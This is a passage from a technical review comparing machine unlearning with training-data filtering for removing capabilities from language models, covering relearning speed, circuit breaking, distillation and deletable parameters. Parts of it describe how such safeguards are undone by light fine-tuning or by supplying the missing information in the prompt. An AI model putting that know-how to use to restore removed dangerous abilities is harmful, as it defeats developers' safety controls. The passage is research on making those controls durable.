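This standard works better for privacy than for dangerous abilities, because a retrained model may still have the ability. TOFU avoids the problem because no other text mentions its invented authors. But Marosi and Antal's chess models ranked the legal replies to a check almost as well as other models did, even though their training games contained no checks. An unlearning method could match those models perfectly and leave most of that skill in place. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2024 that removing data doesn't remove what a model can work out from the rest. Shumailov and colleagues, also in 2024, argued that a user can put the missing information back through the prompt, as happened when the filtered biology models could read an abstract.

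Matching a retrained model's answers is also weak evidence of what remains in the parameters. Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages. Afterward the two models' predictions hardly differed, so by that measure the bilingual model had unlearned Korean.

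When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random parameters and copied the same predictions as the formerly bilingual one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copying models had the same teacher and gave nearly the same answers, so the difference between them must have come from what the formerly bilingual model's parameters still contained. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from models that kept addition and subtraction.

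### How fast each kind of model relearns

Deeb and Roger (2024) found in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that models can recover unlearned information with little further training. Filtered models can often learn the missing information with little further training too, so it is more useful to ask how much longer they take than unlearned models.

Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never trained on replies to check with models that had learned the skill and then lost it through gradient ascent, misdirection of their internal states, or continued training without replies to check. To keep a higher starting score from counting as an advantage, they started counting the never-trained model's tokens only once it gave legal moves as much probability as the other model did at the start. From there, it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the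 other model to reach the chosen level.

Gradient ascent evidently hid the skill of replying to check without destroying it. When ordinary chess training resumed, still without replies to check as targets, the treated models' competence rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps. The competence of models never trained on those replies changed by less than 0.03.

With only a tenth of the replies back in the training data, 51 of the 52 models that had once had the skill reached the chosen level, and 26 of them were already at that level before the replies were added. Only 5 of the 13 models never trained in the skill reached it. A few stray examples in later training data are therefore a greater risk for a developer who relies on unlearning than for one who leaves the data out from the start.

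Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison in medicine by applying RMU to an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its medical loss started much higher than that of any filtered model but dropped steeply as soon as fine-tuning began. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Their RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology to recover, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 or 92 million, depending on how much the filter deleted.

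The table shows how many times more tokens a model needed when the data was left out than when the ability was unlearned.

| Removed domain | How the data was left out | Ratio of tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, replies to check | Never a training target | 5–20 |
| Molecules, closing a ring | Never a training target | 4–11 |
| Web text, subject–verb agreement | Never a training target | 0.8–2.7 |
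| Medicine | Document filter | 1.5 |
| Medicine | Loss masking | 3 |
| Medicine | Token removal | 13 |
| Wikipedia, biology | Filter for biology articles | 6.5 |
| Wikipedia, biology | Filter that also deleted neighbouring subjects | 7 |

The experiments measured recovery in different ways, so the ratios are easier to compare within a domain than between domains. Leaving the data out was more thorough by nearly all of them. The possible exception is subject–verb agreement, where unlearning barely worked in the first place. The unlearned models still chose the right verb form 61% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% or 51% for models never trained to predict those verbs.

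In medicine, the type of filter mattered more than the choice between filtering and unlearning, since document filtering was only slightly harder to reverse than RMU. Rathi and Radford also found that RMU's resistance to reversal fell faster than filtering's as their models grew, so the difference may be larger in commercial models. A skill can be easy to restore even when the ratio is high, since even the models never trained on chess needed little data to learn it.

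### Circuit breaking and filtering together

O'Brien and colleagues found that *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training, does better than filtering in one respect. The method adds small sets of parameters at several layers of a finished model and trains them to leave the internal state unchanged for harmless text, but to turn it at right angles to the original state for harmful text. As in RMU, the aim is to make the model's processing of the subject useless.

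Circuit breaking and filtering were about equally effective on the first tests, but fine-tuning on harmless text undid only circuit breaking, presumably because the circuit-broken model still had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who describe the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

Circuit breaking works better than filtering when the prompt contains the answer, because it disrupts how the model processes any text on the subject, including text in the prompt. Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt also helped models with both safeguards less than it helped models with filtering alone.

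Combining data filtering with circuit breaking is most useful where the developer controls fine-tuning, as with a model on a company's own servers. If anyone can download the model, a user can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning on ordinary data, which leaves only the filtering.

### Which facts survive unlearning

Unlearning may also remove some facts more thoroughly than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether this depends on how closely a fact is connected to the rest of what a model knows. They asked four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, about Harry Potter and United States senators. For each subject, they mapped which names occur together in the source texts. They then scored each question higher the more names it mentions and the closer those names are to the central figures.

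Before unlearning, the models answered questions with high scores correctly more often. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues then applied two methods:

- *Overwriting* trains the model to continue passages about the subject with generic text. The correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33.
- *Gradient ascent*, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions, reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25.

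They conclude that overwriting covers up knowledge that is still intact, while gradient ascent damages parameters that closely connected facts share. Consistent with this, the largest model's share of correct answers about senators fell from 55.5% to 50.6% with overwriting and to 29.4% with gradient ascent.

However, the score measures the question more than the fact. A question that mentions more names also gives more clues, which could explain why rewriting questions to raise their scores increased the overwritten models' correct answers from 11% to 69%. Some of the results for gradient ascent also conflict. Questions that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, so the negative correlation suggests that models treated with gradient ascent should have done worse on them than on plain questions, but they did better in all eight comparisons.

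The explanation is therefore uncertain. A model that fails a plain question may still answer it correctly when it is reworded, so a developer can't confirm unlearning by testing only one wording of each question. Tests of filtered models need varied wordings too, although the study did not include any filtered models.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean suggests a way to make unlearning last. The copy that started from random parameters was hard to teach Korean because it had never learned any. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had gone through unlearning, so they didn't need to train a model on perfectly filtered data first.

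*Distillation* trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities an existing model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the removed domain in the teacher with gradient ascent, RMU or the method that evens out its probabilities. They then distilled the teacher into a student of the same size, using unlabelled text. The students relearned the removed domain much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

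The result depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the teacher with evened-out probabilities. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant than the other teacher's student, but more resistant than the RMU teacher itself.

Distillation into a new model takes about as much work as training one, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. The damaged parameters are

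(1 − α)·(unlearned parameters) + α·β·(random noise)

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the model starts again from random parameters. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, 40% of each parameter's value remains, along with a little noise. Distilling the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged one then restores the abilities meant to be kept. More damage makes the removal more lasting, but the repair takes longer. Lee and colleagues report that the strongest setting was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

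That figure excludes the cost of training the original model. A developer who hasn't trained one yet would have to pay for that too, so filtering from the start would usually be cheaper if the labels were good enough. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and unlearning first would add little to their costs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of relearning, so the method has been tested much less harshly than their own filter.

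Distillation makes unlearning more thorough by turning it into another way of leaving data out. The student model trains on the outputs of the unlearned teacher, which leave out what the teacher unlearned.

### Storing a subject where it can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues argue that filters are too sensitive to bad labels, which are hard to avoid in a large corpus. They instead let the model learn the removed domain, but in a small set of reserved parameters that they can delete later. The method, which builds on earlier work by Cloud and colleagues, treats three kinds of training text differently:

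1. Text labelled as belonging to the removed domain changes only the reserved parameters.
2. For text labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to do without them.
3. Unlabelled text, which may contain either, can change every parameter.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The advantage over a filter comes from the third group, the unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in the removed domain, unlabelled text from that domain mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the removed domain. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. Once they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English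 and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had effectively leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter with the same gaps would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In this experiment, the missed data was a random sample of the Spanish text. If a classifier missed a whole topic instead, the reserved parameters might never absorb it.

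The Wikipedia experiment labelled articles with an existing classifier that made natural mistakes. A mild filter deleted the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model with deletable parameters became worse at biology than either filtered model, and it predicted the neighbouring subjects better than the strictly filtered one did. But it was only as resistant to relearning as the strictly filtered model, since both needed 92 million tokens to recover. Some of that resistance may also be because the model was weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, it eventually recovered along the same course as the mildly filtered model.

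The compute penalty was 5% to 6% of the training compute relative to an unfiltered model. It is larger relative to a filtered model, because filtering leaves more compute for the retained domains. In the Spanish experiment, the final model was about as good at English as a model that was only 80% of the way through training on data from a filter that removed 99% of the Spanish. But a single training run produces two models, one with the removed domain for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

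### Unlearning during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines filtering with gradient ascent during training. It first removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical quarter of the removed text, using them as examples of what not to learn.

The table shows how many tokens of medical papers the largest models (about a billion parameters) needed to match the unfiltered model's medical loss.

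| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

Adding RMU after training increased the filter's resistance by only about half, while gradient ascent during training increased it twentyfold. The advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. DETER hardly changed the loss on general text, but it lowered performance on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering did.

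One of the design tests again shows that a high loss at the start of fine-tuning is a poor measure of how thorough unlearning was. The training procedure keeps running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi tried sharing these between ordinary training and gradient ascent. In a model with 113 million parameters, sharing raised the medical loss by 11 nats, compared with 0.5 nats when they kept the averages separate. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the two models needed about the same number of tokens to recover. Sharing also ruined the model's predictions in biology.

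DETER's advantage is twentyfold, but even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model trained on, and every method failed within the amount of fine-tuning that Glarou and Jaggi allowed. They also trained only one model of each kind. On medical exam questions, the DETER model stayed worse than the document-filtered model throughout the fine-tuning, but by the end it did no worse than the token-filtered model. It is still unclear whether DETER leaves a model with less medical knowledge or mainly makes medicine slower to learn.
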